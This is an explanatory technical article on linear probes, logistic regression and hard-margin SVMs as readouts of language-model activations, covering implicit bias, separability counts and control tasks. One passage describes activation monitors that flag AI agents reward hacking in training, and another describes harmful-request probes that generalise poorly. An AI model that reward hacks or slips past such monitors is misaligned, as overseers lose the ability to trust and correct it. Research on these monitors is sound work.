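# Linear probes and hard-margin support vector machines as readouts of neural network representations

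## What a linear readout is and what is inferred from it

A linear readout is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the internal numbers of a neural network to learn what information those numbers carry. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, and assigns one of two labels depending on whether the total is above or below a threshold. Most papers call such a classifier a linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, likened probes to thermometers because a researcher can place one at every layer of a network and take readings without changing the network. Belinkov (2021), in the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to slightly earlier studies, from 2015, that predicted linguistic properties from word vectors.

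Researchers often choose the weights with logistic regression. Another method, the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), uses a stricter criterion and can produce a different boundary from the same data. Whether the difference matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

### Activations, layers and tokens

A neural network processes each input in stages called layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers called its activation. Probing treats an activation with d numbers as a point in d-dimensional space.

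Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a separate activation for each token at each layer. Nearly all language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to the activation it receives. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has typical dimensions, with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. A twenty-token sentence therefore yields 640 points in a 4,096-dimensional space, one for each token after each layer. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes on live models, calls the residual stream the standard site for probing.

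The researcher has to pick a token as well as a layer. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole input. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, therefore used the last token of the prompt. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, chose the token position by experiment. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt that ended in a false statement, swapped in one activation at a time from a run where the statement was true, and recorded how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". One group of influential activations was over the end of the statement and its closing punctuation, so they took their readings there.

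### The steps of a probing experiment

One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets consists of sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", some true and some false. They ran the model on every sentence without changing its weights, and saved the activation at the chosen layer and token together with the sentence's label. They fitted the readout on a random 80% of these labelled activations and tested it on the other 20%. The held-out accuracy is the fraction of that 20% that the readout classified correctly.

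Many researchers standardise the activations before fitting a linear readout, shifting and rescaling each coordinate so that all of them have the same mean and spread. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) does this and fits a separate logistic probe after every layer.

The held-out examples guard against overfitting, since a readout with 4,096 weights can easily fit chance patterns in a few hundred sentences. Alain and Bengio warned that readings from a probe that merely overfits would be "entirely meaningless". But the held-out sentences share a template, and any quirks it has, with the training sentences, so Marks and Tegmark also tested their readouts on datasets of another kind, such as claims about what Spanish words mean.

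### Losses, margin and support vectors

Write x for an activation and y for its label, +1 or −1. A linear probe has a weight vector w and an offset b, and it predicts +1 when w·x + b is positive. Multiply that score by the true label and call the result s:

s = y(w·x + b)

The prediction is correct exactly when s is positive. A loss function uses s to penalize predictions that are wrong or only narrowly correct, and fitting means finding the w and b that minimize the total penalty over the training examples.

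A logistic probe minimises the average logistic loss over the n training points, usually with an L2 penalty on long weight vectors:

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−s)) + λ‖w‖²

The probe converts its score w·x + b into a probability for the label +1, given by 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b))). The logistic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigns to the true label. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty on long weight vectors.

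A soft-margin SVM uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), and minimises

‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − s)

Here C is the price of an error, so a large C does roughly what a small λ does. The two losses compare like this:

| s | Logistic loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong) | 1.31 | 2 |
| 0 (on the boundary) | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 (right) | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 (right by a wide distance) | 0.05 | 0 |

The hinge loss is zero once s reaches 1, whereas the logistic loss only approaches zero as s grows. Every training point therefore has some influence on a logistic probe, even if it lies far on the correct side of the boundary.

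The hard-margin SVM allows no errors at all. It solves this problem:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training point

The distance from a point to the plane is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. At the solution, |w·x + b| = 1 for the nearest points, so their distance from the plane, called the margin, is 1/‖w‖. Minimizing ‖w‖ therefore maximizes the margin. (Some authors measure the margin from one class to the other, which gives 2/‖w‖.) If no plane separates the two classes, no w and b satisfy all the constraints, so the hard-margin SVM has no solution. If a separating plane exists, the solution is unique, and a soft-margin SVM with a large enough C finds the same plane. On separable data, a logistic probe trained without a penalty also turns towards the hard-margin direction as training continues.

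Cortes and Vapnik (1995), who introduced the soft margin in *Support-Vector Networks*, explain that the widest margin is desirable because many planes may separate the training data in a space with very many dimensions, and not all of them will do well on new data. Cortes and Vapnik call the training points with s equal to 1 the support vectors, and these points alone determine the plane.

Suppose a two-dimensional dataset has positive points at (1, −1), (1, 1) and (4, 9), and negative points at (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−4, −9). The hard-margin boundary is the vertical axis. Its margin is 1, and no line can have a larger one, since (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are only 2 apart. The four points nearest the axis are the support vectors. The two far points have no influence, so moving (4, 9) to (40, 90) would leave the boundary where it is. *Sparsity-Probe* (2021) defines two sets as separable when their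 convex hulls do not meet. A set's convex hull is the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around its points. In this example, the hulls are two triangles with a gap of width 2 between them.

The mean-difference readout, also called mass-mean, diffMean or difference-in-means, is computed from the class averages without minimising a loss. Its direction runs from the average activation of the negative class to that of the positive class, and the boundary usually crosses the line between the two averages at its midpoint, at a right angle. In the drawing the averages are (2, 3) and (−2, −3), so the direction is (4, 6) and the boundary passes through the origin. The point (1, −1) scores 4 − 6 = −2, which puts it on the wrong side, and (−1, 1) is also on the wrong side. A vertical line separates all six training points perfectly, but the readout misclassifies these two because the two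 far points shift the averages.

Researchers give different reasons for their choice of linear readout. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) groups the linear SVM with the mean-difference readout as geometric probes, used to find a separating plane and the direction perpendicular to it. It puts logistic regression in another group, fitted to maximize the probability of the observed labels.

### Four claims

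A researcher who reports that a probe "works" may mean any of the following:

- The label can be predicted from the activations.
- These training points are linearly separable.
- The underlying classes are linearly separable, so that some plane will also be right about examples nobody has collected yet.
- The network itself uses the information.

In September 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, published *Models know when they're reward hacking*. It describes activation monitors that flag an AI agent for cheating on its task to collect the reward. The monitors use a signal that Goodfire found as a mean difference on simple synthetic code examples. An engineer who pauses a training run because of such a flag needs the signal to predict cheating on tasks unlike those examples. The claim in the title, that models "know" they are cheating, is about the network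 itself, and accuracy alone cannot establish it.

Held-out accuracy measures how well a probe predicts labels on new examples, but it has to be compared with a baseline. If nine examples in ten carry the same label, always guessing that label gives 90% accuracy. A less obvious baseline is the accuracy of a probe on the untrained network. Alain and Bengio probed a small image network for handwritten digits while its weights were still random, and found that the test error fell from 8% to 2% across the untrained layers. High accuracy at some layer therefore shows that a linear rule can recover the label there, but not that training made this possible.

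Training error, rather than held-out accuracy, is the test of whether the training points are linearly separable. Zero error proves that they are, because the fitted plane separates them. Nonzero error is much weaker evidence against separability, since a penalty may have led the probe to accept a few errors in exchange for smaller weights, or the fitting program may have stopped early. *RAPTOR* (2026) ran this check on six text datasets at 28 layers each, using linear SVMs with very high values of C, and reached zero training error in 152 of the 168 cases. Because some of the runs ended in convergence warnings, *RAPTOR* treats the result as a diagnostic signal rather than a certificate. Incomplete convergence would mainly cause separable cases to be missed, so 152 is probably a lower bound on the number of separable cases.

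A perfect fit to the training examples does not show that the underlying classes are linearly separable. In thousands of dimensions, a small enough set of points is almost always separable however it is labeled, so a readout can fit perfectly and still do no better than guessing on held-out examples. Held-out accuracy is better evidence, but it is not conclusive. If a readout makes no mistakes on 300 held-out examples, its true error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, which is close to separability but does not establish it. A held-out mistake does not refute separability either, since a different plane might have classified that example correctly.

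*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that relates prediction to separability. A feature is linearly represented at a given place in a model, for a given distribution of inputs, if some linear map predicts it from the activations there with an expected loss of at most ε, a tolerance stated in advance. If the loss is the share of errors, an ε of 0.05 requires a readout that is right at least 95% of the time, and an ε of zero requires separable classes. Many papers establish something like 95% accuracy and then write as if they had established separability.

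The margin offers some help here, but doubling every activation doubles it, so it has to be compared with the spread of the points. A wide margin on a small sample may also shrink with more examples. Cortes and Vapnik give a related result that does not depend on the units of the activations. If a maximum-margin plane separates the training data, its expected error rate on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training points. Finding 30 support vectors among 1,000 points suggests an error rate of about 3% or less. High-dimensional activations can easily produce as many as 900, which would raise that figure to about 90% and make the bound almost uninformative.

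All of this assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect harmful requests to the language model Gemma-3-4b-it. One probe scored 99.6% on held-out data of the kind it was trained on, but 29.5% and 34.2% on two other collections of harmful requests. The 99.6% score was a sound measure of the probe's performance on the first kind of data, but not on harmful requests in general.

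A probe does not show whether the network uses the information, because the probe is fitted afterwards and plays no part in what the network computes. Lee and colleagues likewise note that probes can test whether a representation has formed, but that testing whether the network uses it requires changing the activation and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. The evidence on how often networks use the representations they form is mixed. Belinkov's review describes one experiment in which adjusting activations with a probe's help improved a language model's grammar on test sentences, and another in which erasing properties that probes had read with high accuracy sometimes caused little loss in the model's performance.

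Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of false statements along a readout's direction and measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change in the model's answers and 1 means that the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, they fitted the readouts to the city sentences and tested the intervention on statements about Spanish words. The logistic direction scored 0.13 and the mean-difference direction 0.77, although the two readouts had classified those statements about equally well. The intervention tests one direction at a time, so a weak effect may only mean that the readout's direction was a poor choice for intervening.

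## A logistic probe trained on separable data

On linearly separable data, a logistic probe lies on a path between the mean-difference readout and the hard-margin SVM, at a point that depends on how long the researcher trains it and how strong the L2 penalty is. Two logistic probes fit to the same activations can therefore have different boundaries even if both reach 100% training accuracy.

### Four points and two boundaries

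A small dataset has two positive examples, at (1, 1) and (4, −1), and two negative examples at their reflections through the origin, (−1, −1) and (−4, 1). Multiplying an activation by its label, +1 or −1, gives its signed point. The negative examples have the same signed points as the positive ones, so the dataset reduces to (1, 1) and (4, −1), each counted twice. Because of this symmetry, the offset b can stay at zero, and a direction w separates the classes when its dot product with each signed point is positive.

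Gradient descent starts from some w, usually zero, and repeatedly moves it a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Under the logistic loss, each training point pulls w in the direction of its signed point, with strength 1/(1 + exp(s)), where s is the point's current score. At w = 0 every score is zero and every strength is ½, so the first step is in the direction of the average signed point, (2.5, 0).

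When the classes are equally large, the first step is along the mean-difference direction, because the average signed point is half the difference between the two class averages. With unequal classes, the larger class has more weight in the average, and the first step depends on the position of the origin. Subtracting the overall average from every activation before fitting removes this dependence.

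The hard-margin solution is ŵ = (½, ½), which gives (1, 1) a score of 1 and (4, −1) a score of 1.5. Its direction is (1, 1), at 45° to the first gradient step.

Both directions classify all four training points correctly, with a margin of 1 along (1, 0) and 1.41 along (1, 1). But a new activation at (1, −2) scores 1 along the first and −1 along the second, so the two readouts give it opposite labels.

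### Why long training leads to the hard-margin direction

No finite w minimises the logistic loss on separable data. If w separates the classes, doubling it doubles every score and lowers every term of the loss, so training goes on lengthening w for ever. The boundary depends only on the direction of w, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where that direction goes. For a probe without an offset or a penalty, they proved that after t steps

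w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the hard-margin solution and ρ(t) is a residual. For almost all datasets the residual stays bounded, and in the exceptional ones it grows no faster than log log t. The first term eventually swamps it, and the direction of w tends to that of ŵ. The starting point does not matter, and neither does the step size, provided it is fixed and small enough. Critics of methods for deleting concepts from activations later built on this result.

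The proof depends on how quickly the pull of a well-classified point shrinks as its score grows. For a large score s, the strength 1/(1 + exp(s)) is close to exp(−s). At w = (3, 3), the signed point (1, 1) has a score of 6 and (4, −1) has a score of 9, so the strength is about 20 times as large for the nearer point, (1, 1). At w = (10, 10), the scores are 20 and 30, and the ratio is about 22,000. From then on, nearly all of the change in w comes from (1, 1).

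The same calculation gives the logarithm. With a step size near 1, each step adds about ½exp(−s) to both coordinates of w, where s is now the score of (1, 1). The score therefore grows by about exp(−s) per step, which makes it close to log t after t steps. Both coordinates of w are about ½ log t, which matches the theorem.

In larger datasets, several points may tie for nearest to the boundary. The limit direction is then a sum of these signed points with non-negative weights. After rescaling, each of these points has a score of 1 and all the others score higher. These conditions identify the hard-margin solution, and its support vectors are the points with positive weight in the sum.

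*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to every well-behaved loss whose tail falls faster than any power of the score, and showed that the result fails for losses with polynomial tails. It also generally fails for the hinge loss without a penalty, because gradient descent stops at the first w that brings every score to at least 1. In the four-point example, any first step of size 0.4 or more ends training immediately with w along (1, 0), which is the mean-difference direction and not the SVM direction that the logistic loss converges to without a penalty.

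### How long the turn takes

Soudry and colleagues also derived the convergence rates. The training loss falls as 1/t, but the gap between the direction of w and the hard-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t. In general, the gap between the probe's margin and the maximum margin also shrinks only as 1/log t.

Suppose the residual in the example has a component of length 1 perpendicular to ŵ. (Gradient descent from zero leaves one of about 0.7 to 0.9, depending on the step size.) Since ŵ has length 0.71, the tilt remaining after t steps has tangent 1/(0.71 log t).

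| Steps | Length of w along (1, 1) | Remaining tilt | Training loss, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 4.9 | 11.6° | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁶ | 9.8 | 5.8° | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10¹² | 19.5 | 2.9° | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |

Halving the tilt requires squaring the number of steps. In the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, Vardi (2022) states more generally that the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the required accuracy of the direction.

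The delay matters only for some new examples. The predicted label of (1, −2) flips when the tilt falls below 18.4°, after about 70 steps. The point (1, −1.1) is much closer to the final boundary, and its predicted label flips only after about eight trillion steps. Training accuracy is 100% from the first step, so it does not reflect either change.

Stopping training early affects the margin less than it affects the direction of w. After a thousand steps in this example, the margin is already 1.39, against a maximum of 1.41, but w is still 11.6° from the maximum-margin direction. That error matters to a researcher who wants to interpret the direction of w or intervene along it, but one who only wants a wide margin can stop early.

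Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, studied the quick early part of the turn. When Bao ran gradient descent on two small datasets, the direction settled near the hard-margin one long before the weights stopped growing noticeably. Bao also proved a bound on the time to rough alignment for the closely related exponential loss, but the guarantee is weak. If γ is the margin after rescaling the data so that no point is longer than 1, the bound typically covers alignment only up to a cosine of about √γ. For the four points, γ is 0.34 and the corresponding angle is about 54°, which is worse than the 45° of the first step. The simulations are therefore better evidence than the bound that early alignment is good.

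Convergence is faster if the steps grow as the gradient shrinks. For the exponential loss, Nacson and colleagues improved the margin's convergence rate from 1/log t to log t/√t by making the step size inversely proportional to the size of the gradient. One can also skip gradient descent and find the hard-margin direction by solving the SVM problem directly.

It is less clear whether a probe should be trained long enough to approach the hard-margin solution. Soudry and colleagues argue for training longer. They trained an image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, for 4,000 passes through the data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, which would normally be a reason to stop, but the share of those images misclassified fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. For a linear probe, the theorem explains how loss can rise while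 errors fall. As the weight vector w grows, the loss on any held-out example on the wrong side of the final boundary grows like log t, where t is the number of training steps, even while the boundary improves. Soudry and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring held-out errors instead of held-out loss.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) argues the opposite for problems with more weights than examples. On these problems, gradient descent run to convergence has an unbounded expected logistic loss on new data, and its predicted probabilities stay wrong by a constant amount. For a broad class of such problems, a probe stopped at the right time needs only polynomially many examples to come close to the best achievable error rate, while any readout that fits every training label, including the hard-margin SVM, needs exponentially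 many. Probes often have more weights than training examples, and the CIFAR-10 run concerns a whole network and a single dataset. The case for stopping early therefore looks stronger for probes, at least where the labels are noisy or the classes overlap outside the training sample.

### The penalty leads along a similar path

Many researchers add an L2 penalty and run the solver until the result stops changing. The result then depends on the penalty strength λ instead of the number of steps.

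Rosset, Zhu and Hastie proved in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that on separable data the direction of the penalised solution tends to the hard-margin direction as λ goes to zero. Their theorem covers the logistic, hinge and exponential losses. They first observe that a weaker penalty allows w to grow longer, so they look for the direction with the lowest loss at a given length.

For the four points, the direction with the lower average logistic loss depends on the length of w. At length 0.5, the loss is 0.30 along (1, 0), the mean-difference direction, and 0.35 along (1, 1). The mean-difference direction does better because it gives the far points a very high score, and at this length all the points still contribute to the loss. At length 1, both losses are about 0.17. At length 10, the loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ along (1, 0) and 4 × 10⁻⁷ along (1, 1), which is lower by a factor of 63.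 At this length, nearly all the loss comes from the points nearest the boundary. Rosset and colleagues show that for any two separating directions, the one with the wider margin has the lower loss once w is long enough.

At the other extreme, a very strong penalty keeps w close to zero, where every point pulls with a strength of ½. The solution is then approximately the average signed point divided by 4λ, which for balanced classes again has the mean-difference direction. Solving the penalised problem for the four points, with the loss averaged over the examples, gives the following:

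| λ | Angle of w from the first axis | Label of (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 0° | +1 |
| 1 | 8° | +1 |
| 0.1 | 25° | +1 |
| 0.01 | 36° | −1 |
| 0.001 | 40° | −1 |
| towards 0 | 45° | −1 |

The probe in every row separates the training points. A fixed λ above zero generally does not give the hard-margin direction, as Soudry and colleagues also point out. Here, even λ = 0.001 leaves the probe 5° away from it. Finding how far the penalty turns a probe on real language model activations requires measurement.

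The soft-margin SVM also moves from the mean-difference direction to the hard-margin direction as its error penalty C rises, but it reaches both exactly. *The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine*, by Hastie, Rosset and colleagues, computed its solution for every value of C. When C is small and the classes are balanced, every point scores below 1 and has equal weight, so the direction stays the same as C rises. It begins to turn when the outermost point of each class reaches a score of 1. With the objective ‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − s), the four-point example has exactly the mean-difference direction for every C up to 0.05, and exactly the hard-margin solution from C = 0.5 upwards. "Linear SVM" is therefore no more specific than "logistic probe" unless the value of C is given.

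Stopping after a given number of steps is only loosely equivalent to penalising with some λ. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* shows that the two paths, suitably matched, differ in direction by at most 45°, and in the length of w by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. In the four-point example, the two ends of the path are 45° apart, so the guarantee does not determine which boundary an early-stopped probe has.

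### What rescaling a coordinate does

Dividing the second coordinate of every activation by 10 changes the signed points to (1, 0.1) and (4, −0.1). They are still linearly separable, because multiplying the weight on the second coordinate by 10 compensates for the change. But the hard-margin solution now points along (1, 0.1), which is (1, 0.01) in the original coordinates. Its angle from the first axis in those coordinates drops from 45° to 0.6°. The point (1, −2) now gets the label +1, which agrees with the mean-difference readout.

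This happens because the SVM minimises the length of the weight vector in whatever coordinates it receives. After the division, the weight on the second coordinate must be ten times as large to have the same effect, so it adds a hundred times as much to the squared length.

Standardising has the opposite effect in this example. The first coordinate takes the values ±1 and ±4 and has a standard deviation of 2.9, while the second takes only ±1. A hard-margin fit to the standardised data gives the direction (2, 3) in the original coordinates, at 56° to the first axis, and both signed points are now support vectors.

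Each of the three directions, at 0.6°, 45° and 56°, has the widest margin for its own way of measuring distance, and none is correct in an absolute sense. The choice of distance measure changes the width of the margin and the direction of the boundary, but not whether the points are separable.

Multiplying all the coordinates by the same factor does not change the hard-margin direction, but it does change a penalised probe. If the activations become ten times longer, weights a tenth as large give the same scores, and the penalty on them is a hundred times smaller. So if raw activations are ten times longer at layer 30 than at layer 5, a researcher who uses λ = 0.1 at both layers in effect fits layer 30 with λ = 0.001. In the four-point example, these two values of λ give directions at 25° and 40°.

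### Where the theorem stops applying

The direction a logistic probe converges to can depend on the optimiser. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) reviews the known cases. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step, still converges to the hard-margin direction, and so does gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers for neural networks, does not. It divides each coordinate's step by a running estimate of how large that coordinate's gradient has recently been, so coordinates with small gradients move almost as fast as the rest.

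Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam, run on the full dataset with shrinking step sizes, tends to the direction that maximizes the margin when the size of w is measured by its largest absolute weight instead of its Euclidean length. For the original four points, both measures give the same direction, (1, 1). After the division by 10, Adam's limit is still (1, 1) in the new coordinates, which is 5.7° from the first axis in the old ones, compared with 0.6° for gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar difference in an experiment. When they multiplied one coordinate of a small dataset by 20, Adam had still not reached the hard-margin direction after two million passes.

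Practical versions of Adam add a small constant ε to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and the default in PyTorch is 10⁻⁸. Once the gradients have shrunk well below ε, the division no longer evens out the coordinates, so Adam behaves like ordinary gradient descent and eventually turns toward the hard-margin direction. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long this takes. If the step size shrinks as 1/√t, the updates become gradient-like after a number of steps proportional to (log(1/ε))², which is about 340 for the default ε. At that point, the classifier still nearly maximizes the margin that Adam would maximize without ε. Adam needs a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε to get closer to the hard-margin solution than any classifier that maximizes that other margin, and 1/ε is a hundred million by default.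 If the step size shrinks as 1/t, the number of steps grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε. The hard-margin SVM is therefore the wrong reference point for a probe trained with Adam for a few thousand steps.

Even that holds only for training on the full dataset. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) set ε to zero and gave Adam one example at a time. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, it ended in a direction closer to the ordinary hard-margin solution than full-batch Adam did. They also proved that it reaches the hard-margin solution exactly on specially constructed datasets. The solution Adam approaches therefore depends on the batch size as well.

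The way the offset is included can also change the boundary. A common way is to append a constant 1 to every activation and treat b as one more weight. Soudry and colleagues note that gradient descent then tends to the solution that minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the standard SVM minimises ‖w‖² alone. The two solutions agree in the four-point example because its best offset is zero. They differ if 5 is added to the second coordinate of every point, which shifts the data without changing its shape. The standard SVM boundary stays at 45°, but the boundary that minimises ‖w‖² + b² turns to 2.2°, because keeping the 45° tilt would require a large offset, which the b² term penalises. Centring the activations before fitting fixes this case.

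All of this assumes separable training data. If the classes overlap, no hard-margin SVM exists to compare with, and an unpenalised logistic probe normally converges to a finite w that balances the errors on the two sides. Rosset and colleagues regard separability as a mild assumption for any finite dataset in a very high-dimensional space, and most of the text-probing cases that RAPTOR checked were separable. The assumption becomes less mild as the number of examples approaches and passes the number of dimensions.

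### What a paper has to report

Only one w minimises the penalised loss, so a penalised probe trained to convergence does not depend on the optimiser or the starting point. To reproduce the probe from the same data, a reader needs to know λ, whether the loss is an average or a sum over examples (the same λ is n times weaker against a sum over n examples), whether the penalty includes the offset, and how the researcher centred and scaled the activations.

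With λ = 0 on separable data, the loss has no minimum, so the probe is whatever the training run had reached when it ended. The paper then has to give the optimiser, batch size, step sizes, starting weights, stopping rule and preprocessing, and should add ε for Adam. Whether or not λ is zero, it should also report the training error, so that readers can tell whether the path towards the hard-margin SVM exists for that dataset.

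## Random labels, XOR labels and Othello boards as tests of separability

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a hard-margin SVM usually finds a separating plane even for meaningless labels. A separating plane is therefore evidence about a concept only if few other labellings of the same points are also separable.

### Counting the separable labellings

There are 16 ways to label the four corners of a square +1 or −1. A straight line can separate the positive corners from the negative ones in 14 of them: the two in which all the labels agree, the eight in which one corner differs from the other three, and the four in which two neighbouring corners differ from the other two. In the remaining two labellings, opposite corners have the same label. If the square is centred on the origin, these labels depend on whether exactly one coordinate is positive, which is the XOR (exclusive or) of the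 two coordinates. No line separates them, because the centre of the square is midway between the two positive corners and also midway between the two negative corners, so it would have to be on both sides of the line.

Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. Let C(N, d) be the number of separable labellings of N points in d dimensions. If the points are in general position (no three on a line in two dimensions, no four on a plane in three), the count does not depend on where they are, and one can build it up a point at a time.

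Take a separable labelling of N points and add a new point P. Any plane that separates the old points puts P on one side or the other, so at least one label for P keeps the labelling separable. Both labels work exactly when some separating plane passes through P, because a tiny shift of that plane then puts P on either side. A plane that has to pass through P has one degree of freedom fewer, and such planes separate as many labellings of the old points as unrestricted planes do in d − 1 dimensions. This gives

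C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

For four points in a plane, C(4, 2) = C(3, 2) + C(3, 1) = 8 + 6 = 14. (Three points on a line have six separable labellings, because only the two alternating ones fail.) Starting from a single point, which has two labellings, the recursion leads to

C(N, d) = 2 × [sum over k from 0 to d of (N − 1 choose k)]

The share of the 2^N possible labellings that are separable equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most d heads. With up to d + 1 points there are at most d tosses, so the probability is 1 and every labelling is separable. With 2(d + 1) points there are 2d + 1 tosses, and the probability is exactly one half.

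For activations with 4,096 numbers, the change from nearly all to nearly none is abrupt:

| Training points | Share of labellings that are separable |
|---|---|
| up to 4,097 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98.5% |
| 8,194 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1.2% |
| 9,000 | less than 1 in 10¹⁵ |

One recent experiment on reasoning traces used 256 such activations. Fitting that many without error with a hard-margin SVM provides no evidence about the concept, because the SVM would have fitted any of the 2²⁵⁶ possible labellings equally well. Likewise, the 152 of 168 cases that were separable in the RAPTOR study are informative only where there were too many training texts for random labels to be separable.

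When there are fewer points than dimensions, a failure to separate them is more informative than a success. If no plane separates 256 points in 4,096 dimensions, the points are not in general position. For example, two inputs may have identical activations but different labels, or all the points may lie in a subspace of much lower dimension. With 20,000 points, a perfect fit is strong evidence that the labels are related to the activations, while a single mislabelled example may cause a failure.

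The count does not measure the width of the margin. Activations that lie close to but not exactly in a 50-dimensional subspace may still be separable under every labelling, but most of the separating planes will depend on tiny differences outside that subspace. Comparing the margin for the real labels with the margins for shuffled labels can therefore be informative even with a small sample.

### Untrained encoders

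Researchers ran into the problem before they began probing large transformers. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared encoders (networks that compute an activation for each word of a sentence) trained on tasks such as translation or predicting the next word. Their baseline was an untrained encoder with random weights. They fitted classifiers to the activations to predict each word's part of speech (45 tags) or its CCG supertag, a finer label (1,327 tags) that describes how the word combines with its neighbours. The classifiers had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, so they were not linear probes.

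The table gives held-out accuracy at the better of each encoder's two upper layers. The first row is for a rule that gives each word its most common tag, regardless of context.

| | Part of speech, all data | Part of speech, 1% of data | Supertag, all data | Supertag, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common tag for each word | 89.9% | 81.8% | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| Untrained encoder | 93.8% | 74.5% | 85.4% | 62.0% |
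| Best-trained language model | 96.9% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 83.9% |

With all the data, the untrained encoder trailed the language model by only 3 points on parts of speech and 8 points on supertags. With 1% of the data, it trailed by more than 20 points on both and did worse than the rule.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the classifier was identifying the neighbouring words from the activation and memorising which tags went with which combinations. They tested this by training classifiers to identify nearby words from the activations. These classifiers did better with the untrained encoder than with any trained one. Random weights evidently preserve much of the input, and a classifier with enough examples can work out the tags from that.

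An untrained layer can also create linear separability that the input lacks. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, considered two classes of input, each filling its own r-dimensional subspace, where the two subspaces meet only at the origin. No plane separates the classes at the input, because each class contains −x whenever it contains x. Xu and colleagues then passed the inputs through one layer that takes random weighted sums and squares them. They proved that if the layer's width is at least of the order of

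r³ log(r/δ) / sin²θ

where θ is the smallest angle between the subspaces, the two classes become linearly separable with probability at least 1 − δ. Squaring helps because a weighted sum of squares can compare how much of an input lies along each subspace.

Unlike Cover's theorem, this result applies to all the infinitely many points in each class (except the origin), so it does not rely on a small sample. Even the separability of two whole classes in a trained network therefore has to be compared with their separability in the same network before training.

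### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and randomised the labels instead. The network was ELMo, a 2018 language model with recurrent layers. For their part-of-speech experiment, they gave every distinct word a random tag, drawn so that each tag was about as common as in the real data. A word kept its tag wherever it appeared, so a probe that memorised the tags could also score well on held-out sentences. This would be impossible if every occurrence of a word had a fresh random tag.

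They called this a control task, and they defined a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, they found:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
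| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes scored almost the same on the real task, but the large nonlinear probe learned random tags nearly as well as real ones. The linear probe also memorised many of the random tags, scoring 71.2% on them. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, then the most popular way to limit probe complexity, did not reliably improve selectivity in the nonlinear probes.

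Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained recurrent layer applied to the same word vectors. The second layer's accuracy was only 0.3 points above the untrained layer's, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe needs something closer to grammar to reach the same accuracy. They prefer to compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials, rather than to thermometers, as Alain and Bengio had done.

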